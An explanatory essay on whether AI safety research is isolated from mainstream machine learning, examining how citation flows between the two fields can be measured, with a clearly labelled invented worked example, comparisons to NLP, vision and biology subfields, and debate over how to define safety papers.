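# Citation flows between AI safety papers and mainstream machine learning

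## What the isolation claim says, and what a citation records

AI safety research is work on preventing artificial intelligence systems from causing harm through misuse, failure or the pursuit of unintended goals. Most of it concerns machine learning, the branch of AI in which programs learn from data instead of following hand-written rules. The rest of machine learning research is far larger and aims mainly to make models more accurate, more capable or cheaper. Critics and insiders have both complained that the two fields have too little to do with each other. Papers list the earlier works they cite, so one way to check is to count how many of these citations cross from one field to the other.

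There is no official boundary between AI safety and mainstream machine learning, so each study decides which papers to label as safety and treats the rest of its corpus as mainstream. Silva and Oduro (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, gave a language model the titles and abstracts of 69,290 papers accepted between 2020 and 2025 by ten leading conferences in machine learning, language processing and AI ethics. The model labeled a paper as safety if its main focus was aligning, interpreting or securing highly capable systems against dangers such as misuse and loss of control. It labeled 2,182 papers as safety, about 3% of the total, and the yearly share rose from 0.5% to 6.4%. Papers on the robustness of narrow models went into a separate class. Counting those as safety would make the field larger and probably more closely tied to other research.

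Safety papers are also distinct from the safety community, which consists of the people, organisations and funders who work on AI safety as a cause. Many researchers publish on the same topics without belonging to that community.

### Where the work appears

Machine learning researchers publish mainly at annual conferences such as NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR, where a few reviewers read each submission before the organisers accept or reject it. NeurIPS alone accepted 5,286 main-track papers in 2025, by Silva and Oduro's count. According to *Axes for Sociotechnical Inquiry in AI Research* (2021), safety had no conference of its own at the time, though workshops and panels on it had become regular at the large AI conferences.

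Conferences are slow by the standards of the field. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety non-profit Apollo Research, says in Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* that even the fastest take about three months. So authors commonly post a preprint, a public version that appears before or without peer review, usually on arXiv. Researchers do this throughout machine learning, so the practice isn't evidence about safety research in particular.

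Forum posts are the distinctive part of the AI safety literature. LessWrong is the discussion site of the rationalist community, and the Alignment Forum is its more selective offshoot for work on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to act on human values. The EA Forum serves effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that looks for the causes where effort does the most good and supplies much of the money for AI safety. Posts don't need peer review or a reference list, and they can draw detailed comments quickly. New members of the Alignment Forum need the trust of existing ones, and its moderators say that working on alignment professionally is not enough.

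*From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (Burden and colleagues, 2023) traces the history of this arrangement. Eliezer Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), in 2000, and Nick Bostrom founded Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute in 2005. Much of the discussion in those years took place in online communities and a few centres, where participants used decision theory to reason about hypothetical superintelligent agents. Empirical work grew only after about 2014, once deep learning had given people a better idea of what advanced AI might look like. Citation counts for 2010 and 2025 would therefore describe very different literatures, even under the same label.

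### Three claims under one name

People who call AI safety isolated may mean that safety authors do not read mainstream work, that mainstream authors do not read safety work, or that safety work is published where other researchers do not look. Any of these can be true without the others, and each implies a different pattern of citations.

According to Transformer, researchers in natural language processing say that newcomers to mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out what a neural network computes internally, do not engage with academic venues and so "reinvent" known methods. If that were typical, safety papers would have a low out-citation rate, meaning that only a small share of their references would go to papers outside the field. But the complaint could be right even if the average rate were high. An author can fill half a reference list with standard papers on network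 architectures and training and still miss the one older paper that already described the method. Someone would have to check papers case by case to find such omissions.

Mainstream academics' suspicion of safety research is older. David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, told Transformer that until quite recently most academics dismissed alignment as "very fringe". Naomi Saphra, an interpretability researcher at Harvard, compared their wariness to how people feel about "someone who's trying to recruit you to their religion". If mainstream authors ignore safety work, safety papers should have a low in-citation rate, and most of the citations they receive should come from other safety papers.

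The difference in size between the fields complicates both predictions. Suppose safety papers make up 3% of a corpus and authors pick references from it at random. About one in thirty references in mainstream papers would then be to a safety paper, so a reference list without one would not be a sign of neglect. In safety papers, 97% of references would be to work outside the field. Even an out-citation rate of 70% would therefore be well below chance, though every field favours its own work to some degree.

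If the claim about venues is right, a safety paper on arXiv or at NeurIPS should collect mainstream citations at roughly the usual rate for its topic, while a forum post with the same idea collects almost none. In a 2023 LessWrong post, which Transformer summarises, Krueger reported the reasons safety researchers outside academia give for skipping machine learning venues: the people they want to talk to already work with them, they do not know how to write such papers, and nobody has the time or wants to. *We Should Prepare for a Larger Representation of Academia in AI Safety*, another forum post, warns that academics mostly read papers that are at least on arXiv. Citation indexes mainly cover papers, so most of the neglected work would be missing from the data rather than recorded with a low count. There are also practical obstacles to citing a post, so a researcher who did read one may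 not cite it.

The evidence for these complaints is mostly testimony. Transformer's article rests on interviews, and its main funder, Coefficient Giving, is also a leading funder of the field the article criticises. The witnesses may still be right, but none of them gives a rate.

Which complaint is right matters because the remedies differ. If the problem is venue, writing papers should help. *The role of academia in AI safety* argues that publishing forces authors to be concrete and brings them tight feedback. In the forum discussion of *Publish or perish*, one contributor objects that a lot of important technical work cannot easily reach people with no background or stake in the subfield, and that pushing it through peer review is often the wrong fix. The reply is that people write sub-par forum posts when they could aim for the clarity a paper requires. *An alignment journal* announces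 a compromise, a peer-reviewed journal with fast review for foundational alignment work that existing venues serve badly.

### An insular community, or ordinary engineering

Silva and Oduro base their description of a closed field on *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (Ahmed, Jaźwińska, Ahlawat and colleagues, 2024). The paper argues that several overlapping communities have merged into one "AI safety epistemic community", a group with clearly defined shared values and methods of producing knowledge. Its members came together around effective altruism, the study of existential risk, and longtermism, the view that the far future should weigh heavily in present decisions. The study covers four sites that reinforce one another: web forums and career advice, AI forecasting, research papers, and prize competitions. In the paper's opening scenario, a computer science student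 joins a campus group, finds the forums, chooses a career based on the arguments there, takes a job building language models, and spends evenings reading safety research on the same forums.

The word "insular" comes from Silva and Oduro's summary of the study by Ahmed and colleagues, which describes the community as having developed "mainly outside of the academy" with its own terminology and sources. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) also interprets the study as a warning about intellectual monoculture. The study's abstract instead emphasises how members have gained influence by spreading through the technology industry, universities and policy organisations. Shazeda Ahmed came closer to the isolation claim in a podcast interview, Overthink's *AI Safety with Shazeda Ahmed*. She said that people post research on web forums without peer review and build on each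 other's work very quickly, and that academic computer scientists take part, "but it's not mainstream".

This evidence is decent support for the claim about venues but much weaker support for the claims about reading. An ethnography can show how people in a community recruit, fund and influence one another, but measuring how often they cite outsiders requires checking their reference lists.

Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025), in *AI Safety for Everyone*, started with the peer-reviewed literature and reached nearly the opposite conclusion. In November 2023 they searched two large indexes, Web of Science and Scopus, for papers that combined AI or machine learning terms with words beginning with "safe", "robust" or "align". They added more by following citation links from 11 influential papers. They kept 383 of the 2,783 candidates, dropping any paper whose motivation did not include a clear need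 for safe AI or that applied only to one narrow domain.

Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh found eight types of risk in these papers. The most common was noise and outliers in data, and the least common was undesirable behaviour by AI systems, the category that includes the arguments about superintelligence. Words that occur together in titles and abstracts formed four clusters: human and social concerns, safe reinforcement learning (in which an agent learns by trial and error under constraints), supervised learning, and adversarial attacks. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh match these, in order, to the aims of older safety practice, control theory, reliability engineering and cybersecurity, and conclude that AI safety naturally extends decades of technological safety work.

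Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh's case that AI safety is hardly separate from mainstream machine learning rests on shared topics and vocabulary. But two groups can share a topic without citing each other, which is what the complaint about reinvented methods alleges. The search terms also produced some of the overlap, since a query that pairs "robust" with "supervised learning" will return supervised learning papers. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh acknowledge that they left out LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, which they describe as central platforms for certain communities, and that they found preprints only through citation links. Ahmed's group looked at a largely different body of work, so both descriptions may be accurate. If so, part of the disagreement is over which body of work should be called "AI safety".

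Gavin Leech approached the matter from inside effective altruism. The movement had justified its interest in AI safety partly by how few people worked on it; the careers organisation 80,000 Hours put the number below 100 in 2017. Leech (2020), in the EA Forum post *The academic contribution to AI safety seems large*, objected that such counts leave out academics whose ordinary work helps. Some research on making systems more capable also makes present systems safer, and some research on the safety of present systems will carry over to much more advanced ones. Leech wrote the relevant share of academic AI work as

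SR = (C × CS × SL) + (S × SL)

Here C is the share of AI work on capabilities, and S is the share on short-term safety. CS is the fraction of capabilities work that overlaps with short-term safety, and SL is the fraction of short-term safety work that overlaps with long-term safety. Multiplying SR by Leech's estimate of 84,000 to 103,000 academic computer scientists in AI gives a headcount. Leech then discounted adjacent work by 80% because it isn't aimed at the problem.

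With invented values of 90% for C, 5% for CS, 2% for S and 10% for SL, the relevant share is 0.65%. Out of 90,000 academics that is 585 people, or the equivalent of 117 after the discount. By comparison, 94 people had posted on the Alignment Forum since late 2018, and Leech knew 37 of them to be full-time. So quite small overlaps are enough for academia to match the dedicated community. But SL multiplies both terms, so if nothing carries over from present systems to advanced ones, the result is zero, however large academia is. Leech accepts this and claims high confidence only that the contribution is notable.

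The safety researcher Buck Shlegeris replied that the discount should be much steeper, because alignment probably needs people who are trying to solve it. He guessed that the dedicated community did about 70% of the work by value. He also pointed out that Leech's nine examples of useful academic work covered two decades, while Leech ranked two of the community's products from 2019 alone above them. Another commenter observed that nobody would call animal welfare well staffed just because many people at universities study animals.

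That last objection seems right about arguments from relevance in general, and citations can help address it. Leech estimates how much academic work could help, whereas reference lists show some of what safety authors have taken up. One of the nine examples is adversarial training, in which a model learns from inputs designed to fool it. Leech notes its use in debate, a proposal for having AI systems argue before a human judge. If such borrowing is common, safety papers should cite mainstream work heavily. If the academic work is as relevant as Leech thinks and safety authors seldom cite it, then their isolation is hindering their work.

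### What a citation records

When a paper cites an earlier work, a citation index matches the reference to a record of that work and stores a link from the paper to the work. An ordinary link doesn't include the reason for the citation. The author may be crediting an idea, using a method or dataset, giving background, disagreeing, or being courteous to a colleague or likely reviewer.

Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh cite Ahmed and her co-authors as background, for the remark that recent discussion has narrowed to existential risk, and cite the linguist Emily Bender as someone who questions what the AI safety community has uniquely contributed. Silva and Oduro cite documents about AI companies' safety frameworks to fault those frameworks for leaving out racial harm. They also refer to the study by Ahmed's group at least four times in their opening pages, but a standard index would store one link for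 all four, the same as for a single passing mention.

A citation does not prove that the citing researchers agree with a paper or share its authors' motives. They may not even have read it, since researchers sometimes copy entries from other people's reference lists. Leech noted in 2020 that Stanford's Center for AI Safety worked on many of the relevant topics without mentioning alignment or human-level AI. If its researchers had cited a safety-motivated paper, one whose authors give reducing risk from AI as a reason for the work, the citation would have suggested that they found the paper useful, but would not have shown whether they were worried about that risk.

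A missing citation is also ambiguous, because ideas can spread through talks, shared code, supervision and hiring, and the most successful ones are no longer cited once everybody knows them. Co-authorship, which Roytburg and Miller used to map the separation of AI safety from AI ethics, is better evidence of direct contact between researchers, but it misses those who learn from the work of people they don't know.

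Even a plain citation count depends on how an index records papers. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh list the paper by Ahmed's group as forthcoming, with a link to a preprint. Silva and Oduro date it 2023. The dblp bibliography lists it in the journal *First Monday* for April 2024. Unless an index matches these entries to one work, it will split the paper's citations among several records. This can happen to almost any paper in the field, because most circulate as preprints first.

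## How citation flow between two fields is measured

To count citations between two fields, a researcher collects a corpus of papers, labels each one with a field, matches the reference lists to other papers in the corpus, and tallies the citations from each field to the other. Studies differ mostly in how they carry out these steps and in how many citations they expect by chance.

### From papers to counts

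Silva and Oduro's corpus included 52,977 papers from machine learning conferences alone. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, started from 102,329 papers at twelve venues. They left out arXiv preprints, partly to avoid counting the same work twice, so their corpus is missing any safety paper that never appeared at a conference.

References to anything outside the corpus also drop out of the count, which can be a large loss. *How Does Research Evolve?* (Muntakim, Khan and colleagues, 2026) describes SciTraj, a corpus of 32,559 papers on natural language processing (NLP), machine learning and computer vision. Semantic Scholar, a free citation index, had reference data for 21,633 of them. The median paper cited only four others in the corpus, although machine learning papers commonly list several dozen works. A citation rate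 from a closed corpus therefore describes how authors choose among the papers in it, but not how they use outside sources such as textbooks, journals and blog posts.

The next step is to assign each paper to a field. *We are Who We Cite* (Wahle, Ruas and colleagues, 2023) counted a paper as NLP if it was in the ACL Anthology, the archive of the main NLP conferences. *Limited knowledge exchange across biological subfields in agent-based modelling* (Pugh, Crossley and Hamis, 2026) started with 22,936 articles on simulations in which many individual agents follow rules. It used a language model to identify the biological articles by their abstracts and sort them into ecology, epidemiology, oncology and a remainder. The researchers checked 150 articles that the model had labelled biology and agreed with 95% of its classifications.

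*The evolution of knowledge within and across fields in modern physics* (Sun and Latora, 2020) used physics' own subject codes to assign papers to fields, and divided papers with several codes among the matching fields. If the codes place two-thirds of a cited paper in field A and half of the citing paper in field B, that citation adds one-third to the flow from A to B. Fractions would suit AI safety, where many papers also belong partly to mainstream machine learning. If each paper has only one label, relabelling one highly cited borderline paper can change how thousands of citations are counted.

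Random labelling mistakes tend to make fields look better connected than they are. Pugh and colleagues explain that mislabelling an ecology article turns its citations to other ecology articles into cross-field citations, so they describe their finding of limited exchange as conservative. But mistakes can also be systematic. A classifier that recognises safety papers by the safety community's jargon will miss those written for a mainstream audience, which are probably the ones that mainstream authors cite most.

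Matching references to records depends on the index. Borrego and Urbano (2025), in *OpenAlex*, found that the large open index of that name had two separate records for one *Nature* article. One record had 66,550 citations and the other had 3,729, while the journal's own site showed 3,473. *Reference Coverage Analysis of OpenAlex compared to Web of Science and Scopus* (2024) found that, for recent works indexed by all three databases, OpenAlex covered references about as well as its commercial rivals. But that result offers little reassurance about preprints, which make up a large part of the safety literature.

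### A worked example

No published study seems to have tabulated who cites whom in AI safety and mainstream machine learning, so the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a corpus has 50,000 papers, of which 2,000 (4%) are safety papers, and every paper cites 15 others in the corpus.

| | To safety papers | To mainstream papers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| From safety papers | 9,000 | 21,000 | 30,000 |
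| From mainstream papers | 14,400 | 705,600 | 720,000 |
| Total | 23,400 | 726,600 | 750,000 |

SS denotes references from safety papers to safety papers, SM those from safety to mainstream, MS those from mainstream to safety, and MM those from mainstream to mainstream. The number of safety papers is n, and the size of the corpus is N.

The out-citation rate is the share of the safety papers' references that leave the field:

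out-citation rate = SM / (SS + SM) = 21,000 / 30,000 = 70%

The in-citation rate is the share of the citations safety papers receive that come from outside:

in-citation rate = MS / (SS + MS) = 14,400 / 23,400 ≈ 62%

On these two figures the field looks open. Most of what its authors cite is mainstream work, and most of the citations they get come from mainstream authors. But neither figure allows for the difference in size between the fields. The expected share does, since it is the share of references that safety papers would get if authors picked at random:

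expected share = n / N = 2,000 / 50,000 = 4%

Dividing an observed share by the expected share gives the observed-to-expected ratio. There is one for each direction:

safety citing safety = [SS / (SS + SM)] / (n / N) = 30% / 4% = 7.5

mainstream citing safety = [MS / (MS + MM)] / (n / N) = 2% / 4% = 0.5

Safety papers cite their own field 7.5 times as often as expected by chance, and mainstream papers cite safety half as often as expected by chance. This comparison makes the field look insular, although the same table made it look open earlier. Both descriptions are accurate, so there is good reason to distrust any claim about insularity that gives only one number.

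The odds ratio combines the two directions. It compares the odds that a safety paper's reference goes to safety with the odds that a mainstream paper's reference does:

odds ratio = (SS × MM) / (SM × MS) = (9,000 × 705,600) / (21,000 × 14,400) = 21

The odds ratio of 21 is the product of two ratios, one for each field. References in safety papers go to safety and mainstream work in the proportion 30 to 70, where chance would give 4 to 96, so the odds of citing the same field are about 10.3 times the chance odds. References in mainstream papers go to mainstream and safety work in the proportion 98 to 2, where chance would give 96 to 4, which roughly doubles the odds. The odds ratio would also be 21 if both fields had a ratio of about 4.6, so it cannot be used to tell which field cites its own work disproportionately.

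### What counts as chance

Citation counts between two fields need to be corrected for the sizes of the fields. *Quantifying the higher-order influence of scientific publications* (2020) found a correlation above 0.9 between citation flows and the size of disciplines, so a raw count mostly reflects how big the fields are.

The expected share in the example assumes that every paper is equally likely to attract a citation. Sun and Latora instead used the share of all citations that a field receives. In the invented table, safety papers receive 23,400 of 750,000 citations, or 3.1%. Against that baseline, the ratio for safety papers citing other safety papers rises from 7.5 to 9.6, and the ratio for mainstream papers citing safety papers rises from 0.5 to 0.64. Both baselines are valid, but the one based on citations removes the effect of a field's general popularity. If mainstream authors ignore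 safety papers, the low citation total is part of what one wants to detect, so the paper count seems the better baseline for testing the complaint that nobody reads safety research.

A null model replaces the simple expected share with a simulation. Pugh and colleagues left every citation link in place, shuffled the subfield labels among articles from the same year, and recalculated the share of citations that stayed within each subfield. They did this 1,000 times. The p-value, the probability of a result at least as extreme if labels did not matter, was

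p = (b + 1) / (B + 1)

where B is the number of shuffles and b is the number in which the share was at least as high as the real one. No shuffle came close for any subfield, so b was 0 and p was about 0.001.

The shuffles also provide a useful baseline. Ecology supplied about half of the biology articles, so the simple expected share would be 50%. In the shuffled data, 58% to 65% of citations from ecology articles went to ecology, because more than 80% of each year's biology articles before 2000 were about ecology and the older papers available to cite were therefore mostly ecological. For AI safety, the simple expected share would probably be too high rather than too low. Most safety papers in Silva and Oduro's corpus are recent, so they made up a smaller share of the papers a typical author could cite than of the whole corpus. The ratio would therefore understate how strongly safety authors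 prefer their own field.

With hundreds of thousands of references, even a slight preference is statistically significant, and every field has some preference for its own work, so a tiny p-value is unremarkable. Pugh and colleagues call random assignment "only a minimal baseline" and say that without other fields to compare, they cannot tell whether the separation they found is unusually strong. The same limitation would apply to measurements of AI safety.

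### Why ratios mislead across fields of different size

A field can't send more than 100% of its references to itself, so its observed-to-expected ratio has a ceiling:

maximum ratio = 1 / (n / N)

Small fields will tend to top any ranking by this ratio because the ratio's maximum is higher for them. It is 25 for a field with 4% of the corpus but only 2 for a field with half of it, even if the field's papers cite only each other. In the invented example, the mainstream's ratio for citing itself is 98% / 96%, or 1.02, and it cannot exceed 1.04.

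Sun and Latora's results may reflect the ratio's ceiling. They analysed more than 430,000 articles that the American Physical Society published between 1985 and 2015, in ten fields. Papers in all ten cited their own field more often than chance would predict. The smallest field, the physics of gases, plasmas and electric discharges, became the most self-referential after 1995, while the three largest had relatively low and steady scores. Plasma physicists may really favour work in their own field, but a ratio with a ceiling would produce a similar ranking anyway.

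The usual remedy is Coleman's index, which measures homophily, the tendency to form links with one's own kind. *Overall Behavioural Index (OBI) For Measuring Segregation* (2021) gives it as

Coleman's index = (observed share − expected share) / (1 − expected share)

Coleman's index is 0 when a field cites itself at the chance rate and 1 when it cites nothing else, whatever the field's size. But *Unveiling homophily beyond the pool of opportunities* (2024) tested the index on artificial networks with known preferences and found that, when both groups formed links at the same rate, it overstated homophily in the majority and understated it in the minority. The invented example shows the same pattern. The index is 0.27 for safety and 0.50 for the mainstream, although safety papers multiply their odds of citing their own field by ten and mainstream papers by only two. In the model of *Homophily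 and Long-Run Integration in Social Networks* (2012), a normalised index of this kind was also highest when the two groups were equal in size and vanished when one dominated.

*Homophily in Complex Networks* (Saxena, Kumar and Meena, 2025) states that the odds ratio for links within groups does not depend on the groups' sizes, which makes it suitable for fields as unequal in size as AI safety and mainstream machine learning. It also warns that the ratio is sensitive to isolated members, which here are papers with no citations to or from the rest of the corpus. The odds ratio still looks like the best single measure for comparing AI safety with another field, or with itself at another date.

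The years a study covers affect the out-citation rate it finds, because safety research has grown so fast. Suppose the invented safety authors always multiply their odds of citing their own field by 10.3. In 2020, when safety papers were 0.5% of the literature, these authors would send about 95% of their references outside the field. In 2025, when the share was 6.4%, they would send about 59% outside. The out-citation rate would fall over Silva and Oduro's six years only because there were more safety papers to cite, but a plot of it would make the field look increasingly insular.

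### What other fields look like

SciTraj is the closest comparison because it covers machine learning itself. Its papers date from 2015 to 2024, with 41.3% from NLP conferences, 30.0% from vision conferences and 28.7% from machine learning conferences. For 2022 to 2024, Muntakim and colleagues found that each of the three communities cited itself 2.1 to 2.7 times as often as expected, while most citation flows between communities were well below the expected level.

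Two features of the design weaken this result. First, all the machine learning papers come from NeurIPS, so references from NeurIPS papers to ICML or ICLR papers are not counted. Second, many of the 573,126 links are not citations. The pipeline extracted sentences stating a limitation, a future direction, a dispute or a causal claim, then extended these to papers with similar content. It inferred another 22% of the links from the similarity of abstracts and the gap between publication years. Papers in the same field use similar words, so links based on similarity will favour the home field to some extent by construction.

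Muntakim and colleagues therefore repeated the calculation on 138,049 real citations between papers in the corpus. The ratios for citing one's own community were a little lower, at 1.99 for NLP, 2.26 for machine learning and 2.12 for vision. Vision papers cited machine learning at 1.12 times the expected rate, while machine learning papers cited vision at 0.65 times. NLP and vision papers rarely cited each other, with ratios of 0.06 and 0.11. The paper's conclusion that all six flows between communities fall below the baseline is true only of the inferred links. The real citations still show the wider pattern of separation, and their ratios are the ones to use.

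Pugh and colleagues studied citations between ecology, epidemiology and oncology, which all use agent-based models with largely the same mathematics. Yet 83% of citations from ecology articles, 81% from epidemiology articles and 69% from oncology articles went to work in the same field. In the shuffled data, the same-field share was 12% to 16% for epidemiology and 2% to 5% for oncology. The terminology also differs, with ecologists mostly writing "individual-based model" and the others "agent-based model".

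The following table compares these fields with the invented one. The ceilings, Coleman's index and the ratios for the biology subfields are calculated from the published paper counts and citation shares. For each SciTraj field, the share of references to papers in the same field is the real-citation ratio multiplied by the field's share of the corpus.

| Field | Share of corpus | References that stay in the field | Observed-to-expected ratio | Ceiling of the ratio | Coleman's index |
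|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ecology (Pugh and colleagues) | 50% | 83% | 1.7 | 2.0 | 0.66 |
| Epidemiology (Pugh and colleagues) | 18% | 81% | 4.5 | 5.6 | 0.77 |
| Oncology (Pugh and colleagues) | 4.8% | 69% | 14.5 | 21 | 0.67 |
| NLP (Muntakim and colleagues) | 41% | 82% | 2.0 | 2.4 | 0.70 |
| Machine learning, NeurIPS only (Muntakim and colleagues) | 29% | 65% | 2.3 | 3.5 | 0.51 |
| Vision (Muntakim and colleagues) | 30% | 64% | 2.1 | 3.3 | 0.48 |
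| Safety (invented) | 4% | 30% | 7.5 | 25 | 0.27 |

Among the biology subfields, oncology has the smallest share of references to its own papers but by far the highest ratio. In SciTraj, NLP has the largest share and the lowest ratio. In both cases, the two measures rank the fields in opposite orders mainly because the fields differ in size.

Oncology and the invented safety field are close enough in size for their ratios to be compared. The invented safety papers cite each other at 7.5 times the rate expected by chance, and cancer-modelling papers do so at about twice that rate. Part of the gap arises because the biology corpus contains only agent-based models, so the count misses cancer modellers' citations to ordinary cancer research. Still, a real safety field would need figures well above the invented ones to be considered unusually insular on this evidence.

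To track citations from NLP papers over four decades, Wahle and colleagues combined about 77,000 NLP papers with Semantic Scholar's data on 209 million papers. This let them count references to nearly any discipline, not only those within a few conferences. The share of citations from NLP papers that went to other NLP papers rose from 5% in 1980 to 20% in 2000 and 40% in 2020. They call 40% a lower bound because they counted NLP papers outside the ACL Anthology as non-NLP. They interpret the rise as growing insularity.

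Some of the rise must be due to growth, because a larger field has more of its own work to cite. Wahle and colleagues mention that NLP was young and small in the 1980s, but object that other fields have grown too without the same rise. That is a fair point, but it doesn't show how much of the rise is due to growth, since NLP started much smaller than the fields they compare it with. Even after steadily becoming more inward-looking, NLP had only reached the average for the 23 broad disciplines in the data by 2022.

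The NLP study also has a baseline that owes nothing to random choice. For each discipline f, Wahle and colleagues calculated

relative prominence of f = (share of NLP's citations that go to f) − (average share that all fields send to f)

NLP was 5 percentage points below average for psychology and about 6 above average for linguistics. The same subtraction could be used to test whether AI safety papers cite, say, optimisation research less than robotics or vision papers do. That is closer to what critics mean by isolation than a comparison with citations chosen at random.

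The result for NLP may depend on the corpus and the indicators. In *Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields*, Li, Jin and colleagues (2026) studied 106,622 papers from 13 leading conferences between 2000 and 2024. They conclude that all five subfields they compared, including NLP, have come to rely more on outside disciplines and less on closed internal circulation. Wahle and colleagues found nearly the opposite for NLP. Since two large studies disagree about the direction of change in a field as well documented as NLP, a single study of AI safety wouldn't settle much.

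### Why two studies counted co-authors instead

Researchers who have mapped AI safety as a network have tended to avoid citations. Roytburg and Miller studied how separate AI safety is from AI ethics, which deals with fairness, accountability and present social harms, by linking authors who had written together. They first filtered their corpus to 6,442 papers, using 114 safety keywords and 102 ethics keywords and then a language model. They found that 83.1% of the links joined authors of the same category, significantly more than in two null models, one that shuffled the labels and one that rewired the links.

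The best-connected 1% of authors lay on 58.0% of the shortest paths between safety and ethics researchers. In the study's null models, which shuffled the labels, the figure was 52.9%. Most of the concentration therefore comes from the shape of the co-authorship network and has little to do with the divide between safety and ethics.

Roytburg and Miller preferred co-authorship to citations because it shows direct collaboration. They write that citation data suffers from noise, "imperfect signals of intellectual reception" and directionality. They concede as a limitation that co-authorship leaves out the passive influence that citations capture.

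A group of social science doctoral students at Columbia University also used co-authorship rather than citations to study a hand-picked corpus of 200 AI safety papers from 2015 to 2025. More than 95% of the corpus's 1,815 authors were connected through chains of co-authorship. The students decided against citations because they could not find a convincing way to weight them by time in a fast-moving field of posts and preprints, and because they considered the meaning of a citation more ambiguous than that of a shared byline. They were also more interested in collaboration than influence. Commenters told them that 200 papers was a narrow base, and one noted that *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 research agenda in the corpus, alone had about 5,000 citing papers.

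Both teams had good reasons, given the questions they were studying. It is less clear whether those reasons also count against using citations to study safety and mainstream machine learning.

Citation data contains errors, and language models have added a new kind, references to works that do not exist. *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (2026) reports that at least 53 of the 5,290 papers at NeurIPS 2025, about 1%, contained such references. Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026), in *HalluCitation Matters*, found nearly 300 papers with them at three NLP conferences over 2024 and 2025, most from 2025. These references have little effect on measured citation flow, because an invented work has no paper in the corpus to match and the reference normally drops out.

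Errors that affect all references equally do little harm. If an index lost a third of its references at random, every count in the invented table would fall by about a third and the rates would stay about the same. Uneven losses can distort the rates. If references to forum posts were missing, for example, most of the lost citations would be from safety papers to the safety community's own writing.

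Self-citation distorts the measurement more than fabricated references do, though it is not an error. Wallace, Larivière and Gingras (2012), in *A Small World of Citations?*, found that about 10% of references in the natural sciences go to papers that share an author with the citing paper. If the same is true in the invented corpus and all these references stay within the field, removing them would lower safety's ratio for citing itself from 7.5 to 5.6 and the odds ratio from 21 to about 12.6. Much of the field's apparent preference for itself would then be authors continuing their own work. A study should report the figures with and without self-citations.

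The main argument for using citations on this topic is that they show which field draws on the other. The two complaints about reading concern opposite directions, and co-authorship links have no direction. In SciTraj's real citations, vision papers cite machine learning a little more than expected, while machine learning papers cite vision much less than expected. A single co-authorship rate would hide that difference.

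**Time-weighting.** An older paper has had longer to collect citations, so it is hard to say which of two papers matters more. Flows between fields are easier to measure because one can fix the time window. Sun and Latora counted the citations from papers in a given year to papers from each of the previous five years, and calculated the expected flow separately for each pair of years. Pugh and colleagues dealt with the same problem by shuffling labels only within a year. AI safety presents two further difficulties, though neither seems serious enough to rule out using citations. A preprint can be a year older than its conference version, so a study that uses conference dates may find papers citing work dated after them. Yearly tables would also contain little data for the early years, when there were few safety papers.

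The hardest objection to answer is that the meaning of a citation is ambiguous. Teplitskiy, Duede and colleagues (2020), in *Status drives how we cite*, asked 9,380 authors how much particular references had influenced their research choices. They rated 17,154 references and reported that 54% had little or no influence. *Leveraging GANs for citation intent classification* (2025) describes three collections of citations that people have labelled by purpose, and in each of them between 51% and 58% are labelled as background. So roughly half of all citations are weak evidence that anyone learned anything from the cited work.

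Outright disagreement appears to be rare. Muntakim and colleagues labelled 1.5% of SciTraj's links as disputes, and that figure is probably too high. Annotators confirmed only 63% of the 15 they checked, because phrases such as "in contrast to" usually introduce a difference in method rather than a dispute.

Weak citations may not be equally common within and between fields, which would distort the rates. Suppose half of the invented safety papers' references to their own field reflect real influence, but only a quarter of their references to the mainstream do. Counting only the influential references lowers the out-citation rate from 70% to 54%. Influence also varies with how often the cited work has been cited. Teplitskiy and colleagues estimate that a reference has a 6.2% chance of having had a major influence if the cited work has a single citation, 15.6% if it has 1,000 and 20.6% if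 it has 10,000. If safety authors mostly cite the best-known mainstream papers, their outside references may be more likely than average to reflect major influence.

Correcting for perfunctory citations requires the text of the citing papers. *Does an LLM Need the Citation Sentence?* (2026) tested whether language models could identify a citation's purpose from information about the two papers alone. Topics helped somewhat, but authors' names hardly helped. The purpose depends mainly on the sentence containing the citation, which most indexes do not supply with an ordinary citation count. Reading a random sample of a few hundred cross-field citations would be an easy way to estimate how many are perfunctory.

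Co-authorship is less ambiguous than citation because it implies a much stronger bond, as *Co-Authorship Networks in the Digital Library Research Community* observes. But it also reflects where researchers work. In *On the relationship between the structural and socioacademic communities*, Rodriguez and Pepe (2008) found that clusters of co-authors in a research group spanning several institutions and disciplines mainly followed department and institution. A co-authorship map of AI safety will likewise reflect who works at which lab or university.

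## Drawing the line around safety papers, with adversarial robustness as the test case

Every measure in the invented example depends on which papers are labeled as safety papers. Researchers have assigned that label by a paper's topic, by the motive behind it, and by its authors' ties to the safety community. These three rules usually give the same label to a paper on catching a language model that deceives its users. They often give different labels to papers on adversarial robustness, the study of how to keep models accurate when someone has tampered with their inputs. That literature is large and heavily cited, so the choice of rule strongly affects how isolated AI safety appears.

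### Topic, motive or membership

The Emerging Technology Observatory, a data project run by CSET at Georgetown University, identifies AI safety papers by topic. It defines AI safety research as work that helps AI systems do their jobs properly, with few harmful side effects, once they are in real use and may face malicious inputs. Almost any paper on robustness fits this definition. CSET's *Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety* describes the field in similarly broad terms, as "research to identify, prevent, and mitigate unintended behavior", and includes work on adversarial examples.

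Topic rules are popular because a person or a language model can apply them to thousands of titles and abstracts. They are useful for studying whether research on safety problems is closely tied to other machine learning research. But they are poorly suited to testing complaints about the safety community, because they can include papers by security researchers who have never heard of that community.

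In *TAI Safety Bibliographic Database*, Riedel and Deibel (2020) instead selected papers by the motive for writing them. Their database, announced on the EA Forum, covers the safety of transformative AI (TAI), meaning AI that would change society about as much as the industrial revolution did. They built it partly to help donors assess research organisations. They included papers written because of concern about TAI, whether or not the papers mentioned it, and excluded those that researchers would probably have written anyway. They gave papers on adversarial examples as a typical exclusion.

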